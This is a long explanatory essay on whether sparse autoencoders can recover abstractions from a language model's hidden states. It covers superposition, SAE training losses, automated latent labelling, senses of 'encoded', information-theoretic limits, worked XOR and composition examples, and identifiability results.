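# Must a model's hidden states already encode rich abstractions for a sparse autoencoder to recover them?

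## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a model's hidden states?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the hidden states of a larger one, which are long lists of numbers. It rewrites each list as a short list of active units, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as errors in code, flattery or lying. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. The units an SAE finds may not be an inventory of what the larger network has learned, because they could come from somewhere other than that network.

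### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. The model that supplies the hidden states for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is called the SAE's base model, or backbone.

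Layers do not overwrite the vector. Each one reads the current state, computes something and adds the result:

new state = old state + output of the layer

This running sum is called the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Some layers also carry information from one token position to another, so the hidden state at "bank" can contain information about the word "river" ten words earlier. Most SAEs discussed here take the residual stream as input.

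### Features as directions, and superposition

One number out of the 4,096 seldom means much by itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers usually assume that meaning is encoded in directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers, and a hidden state can contain more or less of it. The standard example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

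Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the assumption as a sum. If feature 1 is present with strength x₁ and has the direction w₁, and so on for the others, then

hidden state = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

A feature here is a property of the input that the base model represents. It may be a very complicated function of the text, but the step from features to hidden state is assumed to be a plain sum. This assumption has known exceptions. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists circular features in the Mistral and Llama models, which each need more than one dimension, and onion-like features in small recurrent networks, which do not fit in any flat subspace.

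A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to each other. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension, and a network can still work with a little overlap. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using these overlapping directions.

Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are only 72 degrees apart, so their features interfere: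 a network that reads one direction while only its neighbour is active still picks up about 31% of the neighbour's strength. The network can filter out these small false readings as long as few features are active together, which is why superposition helps only when features are sparse.

### The equations

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Let h be a hidden state with d numbers. The encoder computes m new numbers from it, where m is usually several times d:

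f = ReLU(E h + b)

E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from f:

ĥ = D f + c

Each of the m units is called a latent, and m is the dictionary width. A latent is active when its entry in f is non-zero. Column i of D is the direction that latent i adds to ĥ when it is active, so ĥ is a constant plus a weighted sum of directions. This is the same form as the sum of features above, and researchers hope that latents will correspond to features, though any given latent may not.

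Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make the following loss small over millions or billions of hidden states:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reconstruction term stops the encoder from producing sparse labels that fail to preserve the hidden state, and the sparsity term stops it from spreading every state over many small values. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. A popular variant, TopK, instead keeps the k largest latents for each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction alone.

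In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, with widths of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, or 8 and 32 latents per dimension. Anthropic's widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents. Only a tiny fraction of an SAE's latents are active on any one token, often a few dozen.

Recovering 128,000 numbers from 4,096 is impossible in general. Sparsity makes it possible because, if only a few dozen of the 128,000 can be non-zero, far fewer combinations could have produced a given hidden state.

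The loss has no term for meaning, uses no human labels, and does not depend on what the base model later does with the hidden state. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats the recovery of any particular structure as a separate outcome that a low loss does not guarantee.

### A small example

Take hidden states with two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and an SAE with three latents. The latents write back these directions:

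- latent 1: (1, 0)
- latent 2: (0, 1)
- latent 3: (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose a trained encoder computes h₁ − 0.75h₂ for latent 1, h₂ − (4/3)h₁ for latent 2 and 1.25h₂ for latent 3, with all offsets at zero. Two hidden states then give the following results.

| Hidden state | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Rebuilt state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 − 3 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 5 | 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) |
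| (3, 2) | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 2 − 4 = −2, so 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 2) |

One latent rebuilds (3, 4) exactly, and two rebuild (3, 2). Latent 1 at strength 3 plus latent 2 at strength 4 would also rebuild (3, 4) exactly, so both solutions have the same reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty is 5 for the single latent and 7 for the pair, so the single latent has the lower total loss. Under TopK with k = 1, only latent 3 would stay active for the second hidden state, which would be rebuilt as (1.5, 2) instead of (3, 2), losing half of the first number.

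We can't tell from the arithmetic whether latent 3 matches a real feature of the base model or is just a compact way to represent two features that often occur together in a ratio of three to four, because either would lower the loss.

### How latents get their labels

A trained SAE is a list of thousands or millions of nameless latents, too many for people to go through by hand, so researchers hand the work to language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used pipeline with three steps:

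1. Run the base model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a language model 40 excerpts in which a given latent fires, each 32 tokens long and with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a scoring model and test how well it predicts where the latent fires in other excerpts.

The third step produces the auto-interpretability score, which can be computed in several ways. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole excerpts and picks out those in which the latent fires somewhere. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the scorer judges whether the latent fires on those tokens. *Simulation*, an older method that costs at least five times as much, has the scorer predict how strongly the latent fires at every token, then correlates the predictions with the real values.

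Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. For example, a latent might fire on the word "return" only in passages about tax, but be labeled "the word 'return'". The label does well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but worse on detection because the scorer also picks out excerpts about returning home.

Paulo and colleagues report that the label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", for a latent in layer 5 of one model, scores 0.95 for detection and 0.88 for fuzzing. A rambling label about necessity, ability, preparedness and opportunity, for a latent in layer 40, scores 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give on an even mix of excerpts. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings agreed moderately with the automated scores, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

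The method uses excerpts of 32 tokens, which are too short to reveal a latent that follows something over several pages. Other latents are easier to explain by their effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covers the text that activates it. The more serious problem for the present question is that the score measures how predictable a latent is, so even a trivial latent can get a perfect score.

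### What counts as an abstraction

A latent that fires only on the token "cat" is easy to label and will get an excellent score. Another might fire on a forged letter, a child's excuse about a broken vase and a spy's cover story, which may share no important word but all involve deception. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported latents for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. They also warned against reading much into the mere existence of these latents, since a model can represent lies without telling any.

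An abstraction is a feature that tracks a property shared by many different words and contexts. Some features are more abstract than others. A feature for animal names is more abstract than one for "cat" but less abstract than one for deception.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, use a rough numerical stand-in called token entropy. They take the excerpts in which a latent fires most strongly and work out the share pₜ of its total activity that falls on each distinct token t. The entropy is

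H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

The "cat" latent has an entropy of 0 bits, and a latent whose activity is spread evenly over 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits. Low entropy reliably indicates a single-token latent. High entropy is weaker evidence of abstraction, because a latent that fired on words at random would also have high entropy. Heap and colleagues say that entropy does not measure abstractness directly.

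### Four senses of "encoded"

People say that a base model must have encoded deception before an SAE can find it in a hidden state. "Encoded" can mean at least four different conditions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, separates the information a state carries, the format of that information, and the system's use of it. SAEs add a fourth condition because they need a particular kind of format.

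The weakest condition is that *the information is present*. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines this as mutual information above some positive threshold, where mutual information is the amount by which knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the property. How hard the information is to extract does not matter. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina. The signals leaving the eye carry the information that a cat is in view, but it becomes explicit only after much more processing. A simpler example is a hidden state of two numbers, each either +1 or −1, where the property is "the two signs agree". The state fully determines whether the signs agree, but no straight line separates the states where they agree from those where they differ.

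*The property can be read off linearly.* Researchers test this with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and compares it with a threshold. They fit the weights on examples labelled for a property chosen in advance, such as answerability, meaning whether the model can answer a given question. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares probes for this property with single SAE latents. The main difference between the two methods is that an SAE is trained without labels.

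A single SAE latent can match a property only if the model has a separate sparse direction for it, one that is active when the property is present and inactive otherwise. Suppose a base model has directions for "cat", "dog", "horse" and so on, but none for animals in general. A probe for "animal" can still succeed by learning a weighted sum that responds to each of those directions, but an SAE would most likely return separate cat, dog and horse latents.

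*The base model uses the property.* To test this, researchers change or remove the information in the hidden state and check whether the output changes. Amnesic probing, for example, deletes the information a probe relied on and then measures the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the original experiments as showing that how well a probe reads a property does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people classify the object.

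Some of these conditions imply others. If a property has its own direction, it is also linearly readable, barring interference, and if it is linearly readable, the hidden state contains information about it. Neither implication holds in reverse. A model can only use information that is present in the hidden state, but if several layers remain, it can use information encoded in a way that no linear probe would detect.

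### Two forms of the claim, and a rival

In its strict form, the claim is that an SAE cannot recover anything the hidden states lack. If "lack" means that the information is absent, this sounds close to a truism, because the encoder receives only the hidden state. If it means that the base model doesn't use the information, the claim is much bolder. Bricken and colleagues worried that more powerful decomposition methods might extract features that the model itself cannot access. This was one of their reasons for choosing the SAE, whose encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers.

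In its broad form, the claim is that how much the base model has learned determines how varied and abstract an SAE's features are. On this view, a weak model yields less varied and less abstract features, and a better SAE could only reorganise what the model has learned. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this reasoning to languages with little training text. SAE latents activate more weakly on these languages, and the paper suggests that the cause may be the base model's poor representations of them rather than the SAE.

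Like the strict form, the broad form requires an abstraction to be encoded before an SAE can recover it, but it also requires SAEs to recover encoded abstractions at least most of the time. People often merge these two requirements. If SAEs regularly miss what is encoded, a rich model could yield a short, dull list of features, and the list would tell us little about how much the model had learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that when a search for some grammatical distinction fails, the cause may be the base model's representation, but it may also be the constraints on the dictionary, the SAE's training data or the encoding procedure.

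The features may also owe little to what the base model learned. They might come from the text, since most words and topics are rare and language is therefore already sparse. Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that good scores partly reflect such statistics, or the network's architecture, without any help from training. The features might also come from the SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE design builds in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these assumptions shape what the SAE can detect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) questions in its subtitle whether SAEs beat random baselines. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, advise treating the features as a useful way to divide up hidden states rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

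The broad form and its rival differ most in what they predict for an untrained network. An SAE should find almost no features there if they come from learning, but roughly the usual features if they come from the text or the SAE itself. Heap and colleagues, who obtained interpretable latents from untrained models, recommend that researchers routinely compare SAEs on trained and untrained networks.

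## Can a sparse autoencoder find an abstraction that the hidden states lack?

An SAE provably can't recover information that is missing from the hidden states. But language models lose very little of their input, so this limit rarely matters in practice. In some stronger senses of "encoded", an SAE can return abstractions that the base model doesn't encode.

### The limit on information

A trained SAE is a fixed function f = g(h), where h is the hidden state and f is the list of latent values. If two inputs produce the same h, they produce the same f, so no latent can fire on only one of them. The SAE's weights also contain some information from the millions of other hidden states it was trained on, but this information can't distinguish the two inputs because the same weights are applied to both.

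The same argument works on average, for properties that the state reveals only in part. Let Y be a property of the input, such as whether it is sarcastic, and let I(h; Y) be the mutual information between the state and the property. The chain rule for mutual information splits what h and f jointly reveal about Y in two ways:

I(h, f; Y) = I(h; Y) + I(f; Y | h)

I(h, f; Y) = I(f; Y) + I(h; Y | f)

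The term I(f; Y | h) is what f adds for someone who already knows h. It equals zero, because h determines f. The term I(h; Y | f) can't be negative. Therefore

I(f; Y) ≤ I(h; Y)

This is the data processing inequality. It holds for every function g, so it still applies with a wider dictionary or a deeper encoder.

Take the three-latent SAE from the small example above, and suppose that a base model turns four equally common inputs into the following states.

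| Input | Sarcastic? | Hidden state | Latents 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (3, 4) | 0, 0, 5 |
| B | yes | (3, 2) | 1.5, 0, 2.5 |
| C | no | (3, 2) | 1.5, 0, 2.5 |
| D | no | (3, 0) | 3, 0, 0 |

B and C have the same hidden state. Without the state, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about sarcasm. The state removes all of that uncertainty for A and D and none of it for B and C, so it carries 0.5 bits on average, and so do the latents. No choice of encoder could raise this above 0.5 bits, but an SAE can do worse. If we record only which latent is largest, then A, B and C all show latent 3, and the information falls to 0.31 bits.

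### Hidden states keep nearly the whole prompt

Collisions like the one between B and C are extremely rare in language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. An injective function is one that gives different outputs for different inputs.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has probability zero of landing in it. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct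 one. If the prompts first differ at some early token, for example, they set an attention head so that the last position copies from that token. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different final states with probability one. The proof also shows that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result covers all of them at once.

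The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Someone could deliberately make two different inputs produce the same hidden state, for instance by giving two words the same embedding. The proof also doesn't cover models whose weights have been rounded to a few bits.

Tests support the result. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models and found no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even with activations rounded to 8 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm goes through the positions in order, tries candidate tokens at each one, and keeps the token whose state matches. It recovered all 100 test prompts, each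 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small without error, but it needs the states at every position. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, though Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

Different hidden states can still be very close together. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' hidden states was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the model and 0.620 in the last layer. An SAE reconstructs hidden states only approximately, so it could easily lose differences this small.

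The theorem also applies to a network with random weights. If "encoded" meant only that the information is present, an untrained network would encode deception whenever it was given a story about a lie. The strict claim is true in this sense, but it rules out almost nothing and doesn't depend on what the base model has learned.

The limit does matter when the text so far isn't enough to answer the question. Attention in these models runs from left to right, so each state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes. An SAE applied to the state at "bank" can't detect whether "river" will appear ten words later, except through a prediction based on the words so far.

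### Information that a limited reader can use

The hidden states nearly always contain the information, so the disagreement is about its form. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to measure how usable information is in a given form. Its opening example is an army that intercepts encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so by Shannon's definition they carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans, but they are useless to an officer working by hand.

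Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the reader may use. Let H_V(Y | h) be the lowest average log-loss that any method in V can reach when it predicts Y from h, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest it can reach without seeing h. Log-loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to the right answer, and a reader who always answers "50%" to a yes-or-no question pays 1 bit. The usable information is the improvement:

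I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information, which corresponds to the weakest sense of "encoded". If V contains only linear methods, it measures what a linear probe could extract from the state. A property can score high on the first measure and low on the second. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) attributes this to highly nonlinear encoding.

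Processing can increase usable information, even though the data processing inequality rules this out for mutual information. Decrypting a message doesn't increase its mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it makes the message much more useful to an officer reading it. Xu and colleagues argue that neural networks are valuable for the same reason. Later processing makes explicit what the input already contains, as it does with the signals leaving the retina.

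An SAE is one more computation on top of the base model's layers. It could therefore also make usable something that wasn't usable before.

### An exclusive-or in four hidden states

In the earlier example, the hidden state has two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the property is "the two signs agree". This is the opposite of exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things holds, so a probe that can read one can read the other. The mutual information between the state and the property is 1 bit, because the state determines whether the signs agree.

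A linear probe cannot reduce the log-loss below that of guessing. It computes a score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b and turns it into a probability. The average score is b over the two states where the signs agree, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and also over the two where they differ. Log-loss is a convex function of the score, so spreading the scores around b can only increase the average loss. The best probe therefore assigns a probability of 50% to every state, which gives a loss of one full bit.

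An SAE with four latents receives the same states. Each latent's direction points at one of the four possible states: (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The encoder takes the dot product of the state with each direction and applies the ReLU.

| Hidden state | Signs agree? | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
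| (−1, −1) | yes | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | no | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

A linear probe on the latents can now add latents 1 and 2 and check whether the sum is above 0.7. The information the probe can use rises from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

Ordinary SAE training would favour this solution because its one latent per state gives a sparsity penalty of only 1.41. An SAE with a separate latent for each sign of each number would also rebuild all four states exactly, but each state would activate two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2.

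Still, none of the four latents represents "the signs agree". A ReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the hidden state exceeds a threshold, so a linear probe with the same weights could detect anything the latent detects. For single latents, then, the strict claim also holds in the second sense of "encoded", because one ReLU latent can follow a property only if that property is linearly readable. The SAE can go beyond a linear probe only through combinations of latents, which people who label latents one at a time will miss.

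TopK SAEs are a partial exception, because their latents compete to stay active. Suppose three latents compute h₁ − h₂, h₂ − h₁ and the constant 1, and only the largest stays active. The third latent then fires exactly when the signs agree, because the first two are both 0 in that case, and one of them is 2 when the signs differ. More elaborate encoders could go further. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) observes that the sparsifying step is the only nonlinearity in existing encoders, and replaces the single step with five rounds of computation.

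Even with a powerful encoder, the loss gives such a latent no reason to exist. Each latent writes back one fixed direction. Suppose an "agree" latent adds the same vector u to the reconstruction whenever the signs agree. The two states it has to help rebuild are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the total squared error is

‖(1, 1) − u‖² + ‖(−1, −1) − u‖² = 4 + 2‖u‖²

This is smallest when u is zero. Any other u makes the reconstruction worse, and the latent also adds to the sparsity penalty. *Making a Spiking Net Work* (2022) describes a similar assumption that unsupervised learning in general will struggle with exclusive-or, because no error signal pushes the network to build what the problem requires.

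The situation changes if the base model itself computes whether the signs agree. Suppose one of its layers adds a third number to the state, 1 when the signs agree and 0 otherwise. A latent that writes (0, 0, 1) now reduces the error, so training can produce it. It still might not appear, because latents 1 and 2 could absorb the third number into their own directions. Real models may often compute such combinations of features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that directions for the exclusive-or of two features are common in models.

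### When a small network drops a feature

Some networks don't store a feature at all, and Elhage and colleagues use toy networks to show when this happens. Each toy network compresses a list of feature strengths x to a shorter hidden state h = Wx, then estimates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of W is the direction for feature i. Its length is about 1 if the network stores the feature and about 0 if it doesn't.

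When a column is zero, changing the strength of the corresponding feature doesn't change the hidden state. Two inputs that differ only in that feature have the same hidden state, so no SAE of any width can distinguish them.

This happened to the three least important features in the earlier five-feature example, when all five were active most of the time. A feature is more important when errors on it count for more in the loss.

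The trade-off is easiest to see with two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The shared arrangement works perfectly when only one feature is active, but when both are active they partly cancel. Let p be the share of the time that each feature is active, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let I be the importance of the second feature relative to the first, no greater than 1. With offsets of zero in the shared case, the average losses are:

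- dropping the second feature: I(p/3 − p²/4)
- storing both: (1 + I)p²/6

Storing both features is better when p < 4I/(2 + 5I). If the features are equally important, the network should store both as long as each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly from one arrangement to another as sparsity and importance change.

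A network can fail to store some features even when all of them are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of network under this condition. It distinguishes full representation, where the network stores every feature, from partial representation, where it stores more features than it has dimensions but leaves some out. The network's width and the properties of the data determine which occurs.

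These results support the view that a weak base model limits what an SAE can return, but they don't carry over directly to language models. The toy network receives each feature as a ready-made number, whereas a language model receives tokens and has to compute something like deception from them over many layers. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise to real networks. Given the injectivity theorem, a small language model that never builds a feature for deception almost certainly still has the words of the story in its hidden state, in some form. But it has no direction for deception, so there's no particular reason to expect a single weighted sum of the state to identify deception.

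### Latents for combinations that the model never stored

An SAE can also return more units than the base model has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes along six directions. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one, which the sparsity penalty favours. The same happened in the exclusive-or example, where the base model stored two separate signs and the SAE returned a latent for each combination of them.

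*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a similar example to distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. If the later layers read colour and shape independently, then "blue square" describes a pattern in the hidden states, but the model never uses it as a unit. Adjusting the sparsity penalty probably wouldn't help, according to the post, and the hidden states alone don't show whether the model uses "blue square" or colour and shape separately. To find out, researchers have to look at what later layers do with those states.

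Experiments with known features are less conclusive than they first appear. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a two-dimensional network whose inputs always contained one feature from each of two pairs. In one test with five SAEs, the latents mostly pointed along the diagonals, halfway between two features, and only one SAE found even a single original feature. Commenters pointed out, and Anders agreed, that the data itself lay on those diagonals, so the SAEs had arguably learned the right directions for that data. Better evidence comes from a later variant in which 75% of inputs contained just one feature. The SAEs then found the original features more often, but still not reliably.

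Leask and colleagues trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on a real language model, GPT-2 Small, then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. The second, which they call a meta-SAE, reconstructs each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check the decompositions, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to pick the latent out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

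Many of GPT-2's latents therefore look at least partly like combinations. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so GPT-2 may also have something specific to Einstein. Even a model that stored Einstein as a unit might well place him close to other scientists and other Germans, which would produce a similar decomposition.

An SAE of limited width can give separate latents only to combinations that are common enough to justify them, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly as properties are added. Ten properties with three values each need 30 latents if the SAE keeps them separate, but 59,049 if it gives every combination its own. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to return to the original features as the number of possible pairs grew. Composition also differs from feature splitting, in which a wider SAE divides one broad latent into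 several narrower ones, although the results can look alike.

The hidden states can also contain patterns that the base model does not use. The Apollo Research post gives the example of a network that processes its two inputs, x and y, as if they were unrelated, although every data point falls on one complicated curve. An analysis of the network's activations would find the curve, which comes from the data. Bricken and colleagues had this worry about powerful decomposition methods, and keeping the encoder simple reduces the risk but does not remove it.

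### What "only refactors" can mean

Programmers use "refactoring" for reorganising code without changing what it does. The claim that an SAE only refactors the *information* in the hidden states is true of every SAE by the data processing inequality, but it would be just as true for an untrained network. If the claim instead means that every latent matches a unit that the base model stores or uses, the blue square is a counterexample.

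An SAE can regroup information that is already linearly readable from the base model's hidden states, and which groupings get a latent depends on the reconstruction loss. Suppose a base model represents "cat", "dog" and "horse" along three directions at right angles, each with strength 1 and each equally common, and the SAE has only one latent left for all three. A general "animal" latent pointing midway between them would remove a third of the squared error for each word, or 1 unit in total, and would fire at a combined strength of 1.73 across the three. A latent for "cat" alone would also remove 1 unit but would fire at a strength of only 1, so the sparsity penalty favours it.

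Now suppose that the base model has learned a shared component for the three words, so that each pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5. The "animal" latent then removes 2 of the 3 units of error. The "cat" latent removes only 1.5, even if it also fires weakly on "dog" and "horse". Unless the sparsity penalty is very strong, the abstract "animal" latent now gives the lower loss.

In this example, the SAE switches to the more abstract latent only after the hidden states of different words share a direction. Combining features instead gives a more specific latent, since "blue square" is narrower than either "blue" or "square". A latent for a combination is therefore weak evidence that the model stores that combination as a unit. A latent that covers many different words is better evidence that their hidden states have something in common, but this similarity may not come from training,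 because even a random network can preserve similarities already in its input.

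## If an abstraction is encoded, will the autoencoder find it?

An SAE often finds an abstraction that the base model encodes, but it can miss one, so a failed search doesn't by itself show that the model never learned the concept.

### When sparse data have only one solution

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out conditions under which sparse data can come apart in only one way. They write each data point as

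y = A a

where the columns of A are the true feature directions and a lists the feature strengths, of which at most k are non-zero. Suppose someone who sees only the data points finds another set of directions, of the same size, that also rebuilds every point exactly from at most k of its members. The original features are recoverable if every such rival solution is just the original one with the features reordered and rescaled.

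One condition, called the spark condition, is that no two different lists of k strengths produce the same data point. It requires every group of 2k directions to be linearly independent. The small example with three latents in two dimensions violates it for k = 2, because the state (3, 4) is both 5 units of latent 3 and a mix of latents 1 and 2. Large hidden states have many more dimensions. Random directions meet the condition with very high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k log(m/k), where m is the number of features. For 50 active features out of 128,000, k log(m/k) is about 390, and a Llama-3.1-8B hidden state has 4,096 dimensions.

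The other condition is variety in the data. The reason is easiest to see for k = 1, when each data point contains a single feature and every feature appears at least once. Any alternative solution must also reconstruct each point from one direction, so it needs a direction parallel to each true feature. No direction can be parallel to two features, because the spark condition rules out parallel features. The alternative's m directions therefore match the m features one to one.

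For larger k, Hillar and Sommer's proofs need examples of every possible combination of k features. With randomly drawn strengths, k + 1 examples of each combination are enough. For 128,000 features and k = 2, that is about 25 billion examples, and for a few dozen active features no collection of text would be large enough. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that they could be lowered. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, which SAEs don't achieve. It shows that unique recovery is possible in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular SAE has recovered the features.

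### Features that always occur together

Variety matters most for features that often occur together. If the base model has directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two features that always occur together at equal strength, the sparsity penalty favours one latent along (0.71, 0.71), just as it favoured latent 3 over a pair in the small example. Later layers may well read the two features separately, but the hidden states contain no evidence that there are two.

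Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate the solution with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This one word is enough until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which would take a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" then work better. Their recovery theorem therefore requires that, for any two features, the second is absent in at least a fixed share of the cases where the first is present.

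An SAE can miss an encoded abstraction because of its training text. If every insincere compliment in that text came with a request for a favour, training would not push the SAE to separate flattery from requests, even if the base model had learned the difference from other text.

### Shrinking and vanishing

An SAE can also lose features at the encoding step. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact solution for a simplified SAE with no offsets, no sparsity penalty, and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. When the base model packs its features in opposing pairs or polygons, as in the toy models of superposition, an optimal SAE's latents point exactly along the true directions, but the feature strengths it computes can still be wrong.

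One of their examples has three features in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. True strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first. The base model's packing causes this error, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same hidden state.

In another example, the feature directions form a triangle, and the SAE encodes true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 as 0.3, 0 and 0. This time the SAE loses information that the hidden state still contains. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would rebuild the state exactly, so a better encoder could have detected the second feature.

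Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when features are so rare that almost every hidden state contains at most one. If dozens of features are active on a typical token, as SAE results indicate, language models are far from this limit. But many SAEs have a separate encoder and learned offsets, which can filter out some of the interference, so the exact formula doesn't apply to them.

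### Splitting and absorption

Abstractions pose a particular problem because text that contains them usually contains more specific features too. In feature splitting, a wider SAE might replace a latent for mathematics with latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, because the two latents together still cover the general feature and a researcher can find both.

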